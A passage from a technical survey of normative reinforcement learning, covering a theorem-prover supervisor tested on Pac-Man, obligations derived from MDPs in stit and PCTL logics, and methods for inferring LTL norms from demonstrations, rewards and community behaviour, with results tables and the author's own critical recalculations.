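5. if no action complies, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It takes each action in turn, assumes that it is obligatory, and subtracts the number of rules this defeats from the number that apply. The action with the highest score wins, the policy breaks ties, and the supervisor saves a report of the violation.

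The tests used the arcade game Pac-Man, with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. When Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared, and it can eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" norm forbids eating either ghost, and a "vegetarian" norm forbids eating the blue one. In the first tests, of 100 games each, a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate 1.70 per game. With the supervisor and the vegan norm, it ate none and won 92 percent of its games, compared with 87 percent without them.

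Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, repeated the tests over 1,000 games with a better-trained policy.

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
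| vegan, and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| vegan, until Pac-Man has eaten a ghost | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 / 0.049 |

Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, nearly always when it was trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor checks only the next action, so it cannot keep the agent out of such traps. A second policy, which had learned to avoid all ghosts, ate only 67 per 1,000 games without any supervisor, so suitable training alone achieves most of the reduction. The supervisor's advantage is that a designer can change the norms without retraining the agent.

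Banning power pellets was an attempt to prevent the traps, since ghosts are never scared if Pac-Man doesn't eat the pellets. The ban stopped the violations but ruined Pac-Man's play. The policy did not take the ban into account and often ranked highest the moves that the supervisor then removed. The next best action was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught it.

The last row of the table gives the results for a permission. Once Pac-Man has violated the vegan norm, a defeater lifts the ban for the rest of the game. Pac-Man violated the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from the extra rewards to get into situations where a violation was unavoidable. That is plausible, but the difference between 55 violations and 43 could easily be due to chance.

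They model contrary-to-duty obligations on Forrester's paradox, in which Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must murder him gently. In the Pac-Man version, if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They tested this rule on one situation from their violation reports, in which Pac-Man risked eating a ghost whatever it did. Under the rule, moving east or west violated two norms and stopping violated only one, so the supervisor directed Pac-Man to stop.

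Neufeld and colleagues cite Governatori for the claim that LTL cannot accommodate an obligation that depends on a violation. LTL has no symbol for such an obligation, but two weighted norms, G ¬*eat* and G (*eat* → *still*), would lead to the same choice in this test. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), two of whom belong to the same group, later report in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that a method based on LTL over finite traces captures contrary-to-duty obligations and exceptions.

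The supervisor's reasoner, SPINdle, took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set, whereas that of Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner grows exponentially with the number of norms. But the supervisor's lesser-evil score counts rules without weighting them by severity, so splitting one rule into two can change the result. The supervisor also has no automaton to record the past, so the programmers had to carry an extra fact from step to step to track whether Pac-Man had already eaten a ghost.

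Later work has varied the logic and when the supervisor acts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) builds a supervisor for the same game in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the theorem prover's conclusions during training, so that the agent can learn to avoid traps. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) analyses the limits of such training and supplements it with violation counting.

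### Obligations derived from the best policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive an agent's obligations from the MDP, whereas a supervisor takes them from a list of rules. Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, is a *stit* ("sees to it that") logic. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds whenever the agent maximizes expected value. They give one algorithm that checks whether a reinforcement learner has the obligations its designers intended, and another that modifies a given policy until it meets them. They illustrate both on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural policies.

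To evaluate such an obligation, the method unrolls the MDP into a tree of moments, with a branch for every way events could go. An optimal strategy in the tree corresponds exactly to an optimal policy in the MDP. Because the logic evaluates obligations at particular moments, a robot that has already entered the bedroom can still be obliged to apologise if every optimal continuation includes an apology.

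Under this definition, an obligation is only as good as the values used to derive it. If the care-home robot's reward depended on speed alone, the robot "ought" to take the short route past the bedroom door. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore separate the agent's mission from its norms. An explicit reward represents the mission, such as quickly helping an elderly person with medicine, a shower and breakfast. The norms have a separate, implicit reward, and the designer states only the obligation, for instance that breakfast should come after the shower on most days. The agent looks for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that meet the obligation.

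Makarova and Abbas write the content of an obligation in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which allows a norm to include a probability. For example, a robot might be obligated to ensure that, with probability at least 0.99, it never enters the bedroom. An LTL formula contains no probability, so the planner has to maximise the chance of satisfying it or apply a separate bound. Makarova and Abbas admit that probability thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components.

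Their algorithm adapts policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly replaces a policy with a better one, by including the constraint in each step. It does not need a product MDP. They prove that it converges, but only to a local optimum, so a better compliant policy may exist. Their policies base each action only on the current state, so a robot could not carry out the care-home errand unless the designer added the necessary memory to the states. They also exclude norm conflicts, so the algorithm does not specify what an agent should do when no policy meets the obligation.

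## Inferring a norm from a demonstrator's behaviour

The planners in the previous sections need norms that someone has already written down. In 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed that an agent could instead work out a norm by watching another agent's behaviour. A *demonstrator* acts in an MDP, and an *apprentice* looks for the LTL formula that best explains what the demonstrator did. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz call this task *norm inference* in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018).

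The apprentice knows the whole MDP, including the transition probabilities and the labelling function. It observes m finite trajectories τ¹, …, τᵐ, which may come from one demonstrator or from several with the same norm.

Software engineers had already inferred temporal rules from records of running programs, for example by testing templates that a user supplies. Kasenberg and Scheutz drew most on a 2015 paper by Chivilikhin, Ivanov and Shalyto, who used a genetic algorithm to find temporal formulas for finite-state machines. Inferring norms is harder in a stochastic environment because a demonstrator can do its best to obey a norm and still break it through bad luck.

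### Fit and length

A formula can fit the demonstrations perfectly without explaining them. For example, every trajectory satisfies G ⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. This formula has only two symbols, so a search for the shortest formula that the demonstrator obeys could return it every time. But an agent that chose its actions at random would satisfy it just as well. The apprentice therefore looks for a formula that the demonstrator satisfies much better than a random agent does. IRL algorithms typically make the same comparison.

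The second criterion is the formula's length, measured as the number of symbols without brackets. G *roomClean* has length 2, and G ((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*) has length 5. Shorter formulas are preferred because a long one could describe the particular states that the demonstrator happened to pass through. Random behaviour would rarely reproduce those states, so the formula might fit very well, but it would be useless from any other starting point.

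Kasenberg and Scheutz use violation cost to measure how well a formula fits the demonstrator's behaviour, because the probability of satisfying the formula doesn't distinguish an agent that breaks "always p" once from one that breaks it at every step.

For the random agent, which gives every available action the same probability, the expected cost from state s and automaton state q is

V(s, q) = Σ π(a) P(s, a, s′) · min{ 1 + γ V(s′, q), γ V(s′, δ(q, L(s′))) },

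where π(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions and next states. The equation resembles the one for planning with conflicting norms, except that it averages over the agent's actions and does not pick the best one. States from which no accepting end component is within reach again have the maximum cost, here 1/(1 − γ). Without that rule, the agent could keep the norm at every step for free, and every formula would have a cost of zero.

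### Assigning automaton states to a trajectory

The apprentice sees the demonstrator's states and actions but not the automaton states, which depend on which steps the demonstrator treated as suspended. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) deals with a similar problem for reward machines, automata that determine an agent's rewards from its history. The learner in that paper sees neither the rewards nor the machine's states.

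Kasenberg and Scheutz assume the lowest-cost interpretation and find it by dynamic programming, using the same kind of list their planner uses to reinterpret its own past. For each time t and automaton state q, the apprentice stores C_t(q), the lowest cost of any sequence of *keep* and *susp* choices that leads to q. Suspending the norm at time t costs γᵗ.

In an example world with one good state and one bad state, the norm is G *good* and γ = 0.99. The automaton has two states, "intact" and "broken", and can never leave "broken". The demonstrator visits the bad state, then the good state, then the bad state again.

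| Time t | Observed state | Lowest cost of "intact" | Lowest cost of "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bad | 1, by suspending | 0, by keeping |
| 1 | good | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | bad | 1 + 0.99² = 1.98 | 0 |

"Broken" always has a lower violation cost, but an agent cannot reach an accepting end component from it, so the apprentice discards it at the end. The violation cost so far is 1.98. In a trajectory of 11 states, the demonstrator might have skipped any of 2,048 sets of steps, but the apprentice stores at most one cost per automaton state.

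An LTL formula is about an infinite future, and the observations stop at some time T. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts randomly from then on. They admit that this is probably false, but the opposite assumption, that the demonstrator went on trying to satisfy the formula, would make every candidate look better than the evidence warrants. The estimated cost of a trajectory is then

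Viol^S(τ) = the minimum of C_T(q) + γ^(T+1) V(s_T, q) over the automaton states q that the apprentice has not discarded.

### What happened and what the demonstrator was trying to do

The *state-based* objective adds up these estimates and subtracts the cost of random behaviour from the start, once per trajectory:

Obj^S(φ) = Viol^S(τ¹) + … + Viol^S(τᵐ) − m · Viol(random).

A good norm has a strongly negative score, because the demonstrator breaks it much less than a random agent would. Kasenberg and colleagues write that the score favours norms that are hard to satisfy without trying. G ⊤ scores exactly 0, because no agent can break it.

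This objective depends only on the states that occurred, so it counts an unlucky demonstrator as a disobedient one. The *action-based* objective tries to correct for this. The apprentice pairs each observed state with its automaton state from the dynamic programme and notes which actions the demonstrator took in each pair. It then builds an *observed policy*, which chooses evenly among those actions, or among all available actions in pairs that never came up. The score compares the long-run cost of this policy with that of random behaviour:

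Obj^A(φ) = Viol(observed) − Viol(random).

The transition probabilities now determine how well the demonstrator's choices would work out on average, so luck in the actual trajectories matters much less.

The method can detect norms that need memory because the observed policy depends on the candidate formula. Suppose the apprentice watches the care-home robot go through the gallery to the ward and back through the gallery to its dock. Under a candidate such as G ¬*bedroom*, the automaton does not track the errand, so in the gallery the robot seems to choose between ward and dock at random. Under the full norm, the gallery before the delivery and the gallery after it are separate states, and the robot acts consistently in each.

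The observed policy ignores how often the demonstrator took each action. If the demonstrator vacuumed on 99 visits to a state and waited on one, the observed policy gives each action a probability of one half in that state. A single slip can therefore distort the score. To handle a demonstrator that sometimes makes mistakes, the 2017 method would need to weight actions by frequency.

### The genetic search

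There are infinitely many LTL formulas, and the number of formulas of a given length grows exponentially with that length. Kasenberg and Scheutz search them by genetic programming, representing each formula as a tree with operators at the internal nodes and propositions at the leaves. The algorithm, NSGA-II, keeps a population of 100 formulas, favours those that do well on fit and length, and creates new ones by swapping subtrees between formulas (crossover) or changing parts at random (mutation). Each search runs for 50 generations, and Kasenberg and Scheutz ran 20 searches for each objective.

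Every candidate had the form G φ. This form suits standing rules such as the vacuum robot's, but it excludes some norms. If a trajectory satisfies G φ, so does every later part of it. The care-home norm lacks this property, because after the robot delivers the medicine, the rest of its trajectory need not contain another delivery.

A run returns the formulas that are Pareto-efficient in fit and length. Kasenberg and Scheutz give no rule for choosing among them, since designers may differ in how much they value simplicity. They suggest that a designer with clear preferences could combine the two scores into one. According to Kasenberg's summary of the research programme, the apprentice should select only one formula from the result, so a demonstrator's four norms would have to be written as one long conjunction. Kasenberg leaves inferring sets of norms to future work.

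### SlimChance

The first test world, SlimChance, consists of the good and bad states above. The action *try* leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, and *notry* always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator's norm is G *good*, so it always tries. It starts in the bad state and produces three trajectories of ten actions each, reaching the good state once in 30 attempts.

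With the state-based objective, 18 of the 20 runs returned G ⊥, where ⊥ is a statement that is always false, and the other two returned G *good*. Both formulas have length 2, and Kasenberg and Scheutz report the same score for both, −0.3139852, so neither length nor score favoured the correct formula, G *good*. With the action-based objective, G *good* was Pareto efficient in all 20 runs.

They present this as a weakness of judging by results, but the tie doesn't follow from their definitions. Every agent breaks "always false" at every step, so its score should be exactly 0. For G *good*, with γ = 0.99, the two trajectories without a success cost 99.552 each and the one with a success costs 98.562. Random behaviour costs 99.505. The score is

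2 × 99.552 + 98.562 − 3 × 99.505 = −0.85,

so the right formula should have won. The same holds for any other discount factor above zero, which suggests that the tie came from the implementation.

In most sets of demonstrations like this one, the state-based objective would still prefer the absurd formula "always false" to G *good*. A trajectory without a success has a slightly higher cost than random behaviour, 99.552 against 99.505, because the random agent's average includes its occasional successes. If all 30 attempts had failed, G *good* would have scored +0.14, worse than "always false". The chance of 30 failures is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent.

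The action-based objective doesn't depend on whether an attempt succeeded. The observed policy always tries, so it reaches the good state on 1 percent of steps, while the random agent does so on 0.5 percent. The definitions give a score of −0.005 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = −0.495, close to the reported −0.462. "Always false" again scores 0.

In five of the runs, the longer formula G (*good* ∨ X *good*) was also Pareto efficient, and its score of −0.940 was better than that of G *good*. Under the longer formula, each success also excuses one bad step, which roughly doubles the gap between the demonstrator and the random agent. A designer who cared only about fit would have chosen this weaker norm. That would do no harm in SlimChance, because an agent with either norm always tries. It could do harm in other environments, where an agent with the weaker norm may spend every second step in the bad state.

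### CleaningWorld

The second test world has 77 states and five actions. A robot in a dirty room can vacuum, which removes one unit of dirt and one unit of battery, or it can dock, undock or wait. Waiting drains the battery unless the robot is docked. Once the battery is dead, the only available action is *beDead*. One proposition is true when the room is clean, another is true when the battery is dead, and each action has a proposition that is true when the robot has just taken that action.

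The demonstrator's norm is G ((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), which requires it to vacuum at every step until the room is clean. The room starts with 5 units of dirt, and the demonstrator starts with 3 units of battery. It vacuums twice, recharges, vacuums twice more and recharges again. After these ten actions, 1 unit of dirt remains. The three demonstrations are identical because the world is deterministic.

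| Formula | Length | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs in which it was Pareto efficient (state-based / action-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G *roomClean* | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 / 20 |
| G F *roomClean* | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 / 20 |
| G ((X *roomClean*) ∨ *vacuum*) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 | 2 / 2 |
| G ((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), the demonstrator's norm | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 / 0 |

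The search generated the demonstrator's norm under both objectives, but that norm was never Pareto efficient because G F *roomClean* is shorter and has a better score. The failure therefore comes from the criteria and the data, and a better search algorithm would not have prevented it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, especially G *roomClean*, describe the behaviour better than the norm that produced it, because they are shorter and lead to the same trajectories. This is reasonable for G *roomClean*, which penalises every dirty step. It is less convincing for G F *roomClean*, the formula that ranked above the demonstrator's norm, because that formula fits the demonstrations but doesn't explain why the demonstrator cleaned quickly. If a room stays clean once it is clean, a robot complies fully with G F *roomClean* no matter when it finishes, even if it first sits in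 its dock for a thousand steps.

The room is also dirty in all eleven observed states, so the demonstrator did as badly as possible under G *roomClean* throughout the observed period. Its good state-based score, and so all the evidence for the norm here, comes from the apprentice's assumption that the demonstrator behaved randomly after time T. A random agent with 1 unit of dirt left has a fair chance of cleaning the room, whereas one that starts with 5 units and a battery of 3 will probably run down its battery first.

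Some of the reported variety is also spurious. Two more formulas, G ((G ⊤) U *roomClean*) and G F (*undock* U *roomClean*), were each Pareto efficient in two state-based runs, but both are logically equivalent to G F *roomClean*. Equivalent formulas have the same violation cost, so the shorter formula should have dominated the longer ones. The longer ones remained Pareto efficient because their computed scores were better by 0.0003, presumably due to a numerical error. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that their search uses only the syntax of formulas and that using their meaning might be more efficient.

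### Different norms, same behaviour

In CleaningWorld, the apprentice cannot tell the demonstrator's norm from G *roomClean* by watching more of the same behaviour, because both norms lead to the same trajectories. A preference for short formulas selects one of them, but not necessarily the correct one.

The choice matters when the apprentice applies the norm in a new environment, and being able to do so is supposed to be an advantage of formulas. Suppose a new room has 5 units of dirt, a robot with plenty of battery, and a mop that removes all the dirt in one step. Under the demonstrator's norm, vacuuming five times has a violation cost of 0 and mopping has a violation cost of 1, so the robot vacuums. Under G *roomClean*, vacuuming has a violation cost of about 4.90 because the room stays dirty for five steps, while mopping leaves it dirty for only one, so the robot mops. If the demonstrator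 vacuumed because the mop damages the floor, an apprentice that learned G *roomClean* has the wrong norm, and more demonstrations in the first room would not have revealed the mistake.

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest, though not for this problem specifically, that the apprentice could make up new MDPs with the same propositions, or alter the given one, and ask the demonstrator to act in them. Watching the demonstrator in a room with a mop would distinguish the two norms at once. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not try this, and it requires a demonstrator who is available for questions.

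Other methods narrow the choice through stronger assumptions about the demonstrator. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that the demonstrator is also minimising a partly unknown cost, such as path length. If a lower-cost trajectory would have satisfied a candidate formula, the demonstrator's failure to take it counts against that formula. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) needs no random agent for comparison. It limits the formula's size and looks for one that fits every example, where no strictly stronger formula within the limit also fits. This rules out G ⊤ whenever a stronger formula within the limit fits. But because the formula must hold in every example, the method could not return G *good* in SlimChance, where all three trajectories begin in the bad state.

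### Running time

An action-based search took about 6 minutes on average in SlimChance and 9 hours 9 minutes in CleaningWorld. A state-based search took about 3 minutes in SlimChance and 5 hours 19 minutes in CleaningWorld. With 100 formulas in each of 50 generations, a search evaluates roughly 5,000 candidates. Each candidate therefore took about 6.6 seconds in CleaningWorld with the action-based objective. For every candidate, the apprentice must build an automaton, combine it with the MDP, find the end components and run value iteration.

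The time for one step of value iteration grows with the square of the number of MDP states. With ten times as many states (770), the same search could take a hundred times as long, or about 38 days. Kasenberg and Scheutz call scalability the major drawback of their approach, which they say is "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), which proposes a faster search, criticizes the running time as heavy even for an MDP with two states and two actions, the size of SlimChance.

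Part of the difficulty remains even without an MDP. Suppose a learner receives only two lists of runs, one that a formula must accept and one that it must reject. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) shows that deciding whether any formula up to a given size separates the lists is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case almost certainly does not exist. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, study formulas that contain only "next" and "and". A fast algorithm can find a separating formula at most three times as long as the shortest, but unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the shortest. They conclude that the field needs efficient heuristics, and genetic programming is one.

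Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede that neither test world needs temporal logic. A high reward for the good state would express the norm in SlimChance, and a high reward for a clean room would express it in CleaningWorld. IRL might easily recover both rewards and would probably be faster. They meant the examples to show that norm inference is viable, not that it is superior.

To show more than that, the apprentice would have to recover a norm under which the right action depends on the past. In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues wrote such a norm for a care robot that must remember whether a patient has given or withdrawn consent. The norm has 15 symbols, three times as many as the longest formula that the 2017 searches returned in more than one run. They wrote that norm inference could find it in principle but would take a long time, and they did not report trying.

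## Faster inference and other evidence about norms

An apprentice can learn a norm that depends on the past by choosing from a prepared list of candidates. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method did this in about 95 seconds, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's genetic search took hours in CleaningWorld. Besides using demonstrations, researchers have inferred norms from a community's conduct, learned history-dependent rules from rewards, and translated instructions from ordinary language.

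### Comparing demonstrations with chance

In the 95-second test, a robot moves on a grid whose coloured tiles mark lava, water, drying places and chargers. It already has a rule to reach a charger without touching lava. It has to infer from five demonstrations that if it steps in water, it must dry off before it recharges, so whether it may enter a charger depends on where it has been.

A candidate norm is a set of acceptable trajectories of one fixed length. Its score depends on two numbers:

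- p, the share of the demonstrations that satisfy it;
- q, the probability that an agent acting at random satisfies it.

Following the principle of maximum entropy, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume nothing about the demonstrator beyond its success rate p. A demonstration that satisfies the norm is then p/q times as likely as it would be under random behaviour, and one that violates it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. For n demonstrations, the score is

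n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ].

They exclude norms with p below q, because otherwise a norm and its opposite would score the same. The norm "always true" has p = q = 1 and scores zero. Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy two norms, one with q = 0.1 and one with q = 0.5. If both were equally probable beforehand, the first is now 5⁵ = 3,125 times as probable as the second.

Computing q is the slow part, and the search avoids most of that work. If one norm implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one has the lower q and scores at least as well. The algorithm therefore starts from the strictest candidates and computes q only when a candidate fits more demonstrations than each of its immediate predecessors. In the test, it computed q for 172 of 930 candidates, taking an average of 0.4 seconds each, and returned exactly the drying rule.

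That result shows that inferring a norm with memory is feasible under favourable conditions. The designers had written a grammar that generated 930 candidates, including the right one, and the robot already knew half of its task. A separate program also had to work out beforehand which candidates imply which others.

This method cannot learn a norm that every demonstration breaks, such as G *good* in SlimChance. It would choose F *good* instead, which one in three demonstrated trajectories satisfies, compared with about 5 percent of random ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost can still favour G *good* in SlimChance.

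The 2018 score also treats a whole trajectory as the demonstrator's choice, including the parts that were due to chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, switched to a model in which each action can depend only on what has happened so far. A direct calculation takes time exponential in the episode length, but they made it polynomial with binary decision diagrams, which store many trajectories compactly by merging their common parts. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, extended the search to finite automata in general, which are far too numerous to list. Their tests still used only a few predefined propositions, and they named faster planners that need no model of the environment as the most important next step.

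Another approach replaces the random agent with one that improves. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as speed and distance. One neural network learns a formula that separates the expert's trajectories from bad ones, and another learns a policy that satisfies the formula. The policy's trajectories then join the bad examples, and both networks train again. This helps because nobody can list every way to drive badly through an intersection. But the policy's trajectories count as bad even after it drives acceptably, so the formula may start to describe the expert's quirks.

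### Bayesian inference over templates

In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, took a route that needs neither transition probabilities nor the demonstrator's actions. The apprentice sees only which propositions were true at each step. Every candidate formula joins clauses of three kinds:

- G p, for a condition that must always hold;
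- F w, for a subtask that the agent must eventually complete;
- ¬w₂ U w₁, for a subtask w₂ that must wait until w₁ is complete.

The last two kinds can also be conditional, so that a piece of cutlery matters only if the meal requires it. A random program generates formulas from these templates, and a formula's prior is the probability that the program generates it.

The likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses is proportional to 2ᴺ. The reasoning is that a demonstration is unlikely to satisfy many clauses at once by coincidence. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores N, but it favoured simple, uninformative formulas.

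Suppose a table needs only a fork and a spoon, and the apprentice considers two norms:

- loose: F *fork* ∧ F *spoon*;
- strict: F *fork* ∧ F *spoon* ∧ (¬*spoon* U *fork*).

The apprentice starts out thinking the loose norm is four times as probable as the strict one. The strict norm has one more clause, so each demonstration with the fork first doubles the strict norm's odds. If a demonstration with the spoon first divides those odds by 16, it cancels four demonstrations with the fork first. Shah and colleagues set their penalty for violations with that ratio in mind.

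| Evidence so far | Odds, strict to loose | Probability of the strict norm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| three demonstrations, fork first | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| two more, fork first | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| one more, spoon first | 1 to 2 | 33% |

With many clauses, the apprentice cannot score every formula, so it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each formula roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. It collects 10,000 samples. On simulated navigation tasks, this took 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

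The main test used 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with eight pieces, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order because they were stacked. The inferred formulas shared over 90 percent of their clauses with the true one. The apprentice found the true formula under a prior that allowed separate sequences of subtasks. Its best guess from all 71 demonstrations under a prior that allowed branching orders added a requirement that the fork come before the spoon, an order people had followed in all but four demonstrations.

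In the simplified example, 67 demonstrations against 4 would make the strict norm practically certain. But the calculation omits a third possibility, that people usually reach for the fork first out of habit. If they do so out of habit 94 percent of the time, further demonstrations will only increase the probability wrongly assigned to the strict norm.

### Acting on an uncertain belief

The output of Bayesian inference is a probability for each formula, so a robot needs a rule for acting on several formulas at once. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, describe four:

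- *most likely*: satisfy the single most probable formula;
- *maximum coverage*: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities;
- *minimum regret*: maximise the total probability of the satisfied formulas minus that of the violated ones;
- *chance constrained*: keep only the most probable formulas, until they add up to at least 1 − δ, and apply minimum regret to those.

Minimizing regret can make a robot follow a stricter formula than the one it considers most likely. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives an example with a fork, a bowl and a plate, in which the robot's belief assigns probability 0.3 to one formula and 0.7 to another. The robot does best to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone. Shah and colleagues also assign 0.3 to a formula with an ordering clause and 0.7 to a formula without it. Following the order satisfies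 both formulas and earns 1. Ignoring it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the robot follows the order even though, under its belief, the order is probably unnecessary.

They tested the criteria on the task of setting a dinner table, with a belief based on 30 demonstrations. The belief covered 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. Each policy set the table 20,000 times in simulation.

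| Criterion | Formulas kept | Automaton states | Order violations | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The policy that relied on the single best guess failed about half the time, because that formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints. On a real robot arm it failed in 8 of 20 trials and the other policies never failed, so hedging across several formulas is much safer for norms of this kind. With δ = 0.3 the robot had discarded the true formula but still almost always obeyed it, presumably because the three remaining formulas together contained the constraint that the best guess lacked.

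None of the four criteria accounts for how serious a violation would be. Under minimum regret, a formula with probability 0.1 that forbids injuring people counts for less than a formula with probability 0.9 about forks. A designer could multiply each probability by a weight for seriousness, but would have to determine those weights first.

### Watching a community

An apprentice that watches many agents is less affected by any one agent's quirks. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests but share a set of norms. If someone walks the long way round a neighbour's orchard, a newcomer can take the detour as evidence of a norm.

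The setting is a Markov game, which is an MDP with several agents acting at once. The agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a territory and a role. The newcomer considers 68 candidate norms of two kinds:

- A prohibition names some actions and an effect they must not have, such as moving onto a cell with apples in someone else's territory.
- An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 percent polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

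For each candidate norm, the newcomer plans as if only that norm applied and computes a value Q for every action. It assumes that others choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q, then uses Bayes' rule to update the norm's probability from what they do. Suppose the shortcut through the orchard is worth 1 more than the detour without the norm, and 1 less with it. An agent then takes the detour with probability 0.27 if there is no norm and 0.73 if there is one. Each detour multiplies the odds of the norm by about 2.7, so six detours raise its probability from 5 percent to just over 95 percent. The newcomer updates each norm separately because 68 candidates form 2⁶⁸ possible sets.

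Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan turn these beliefs into behaviour in two ways. Under *thresholding*, the agent complies with every norm whose probability exceeds a fixed level. At a threshold of 0.95, a norm with probability 0.6 has no effect. Under *sampling*, the agent draws a set of norms according to its beliefs, follows that set for ten steps and draws again, so it follows a norm with probability 0.6 about 60 percent of the time. Sampling lets agents try out norms they are unsure of, but it works poorly for obligations. If fulfilling this norm takes 20 steps, the agent must draw it twice in a row, which happens with probability 0.36.

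In the first of four experiments, a newcomer using thresholding watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps it had found 83 percent of the true norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it inferred were true, which means roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones. The method therefore infers far too many norms, but it is fast compared with learners that have no model of the environment, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say need millions of steps.

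Some of the mistakes have clear causes. The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so nobody moved while it was more than 55 percent polluted, and newcomers concluded that moving then was forbidden. Newcomers also updated their belief in each rule separately, which let them accept several overlapping versions of one rule. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples but often failed to catch up with the cleaner. Newcomers took these failures as evidence that the duty did not exist, so their average belief in it was only 0.4.

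The remaining experiments looked at whole groups:

- With the five norms in force, the agents collected more reward in total and fewer apple fields dried out.
- When agents died and novices replaced them, a prohibition on overpicking survived even with lifespans of 50 steps. Obligations faded even with lifespans of 600, since novices rarely saw them in action and sampling interrupted the agents who tried to fulfil them.
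- Three novices with no norms to copy converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose.

The pointless norms show how an error can spread through a group of such learners. An agent that wrongly believes a norm exists complies with it, the others take its compliance as evidence of the norm, and soon they all expect compliance.

*NormGym* (2026) tests whether a learner can pick up a particular community's norms from behaviour and apply them in new situations. The norms are arbitrary, so the learner cannot rely on familiar conventions. The survey in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the problem of telling one individual's norms from a society's as partly open.

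### Rules behind rewards

An agent that receives rewards can also look for the rule that generates them. Suppose the care-home robot goes through the gallery to the ward, comes back through the gallery, and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the dock. On another day it turns round in the gallery, returns to the dock, and receives a reward of 0. The same move from gallery to dock produced different rewards, so no Markovian reward function on the robot's location fits both days.

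A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that reads the labels of successive states and gives a reward on each transition. Here two states are enough, one for "ward not yet visited" and one for "ward visited". Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2020) then had agents learn the machine itself. In Xu's version, the agent keeps a smallest machine that reproduces every reward so far and uses it to learn a policy. When a trajectory's rewards differ from the machine's, the agent adds the trajectory to its examples and searches for a new machine. The learner in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* does not need rewards.

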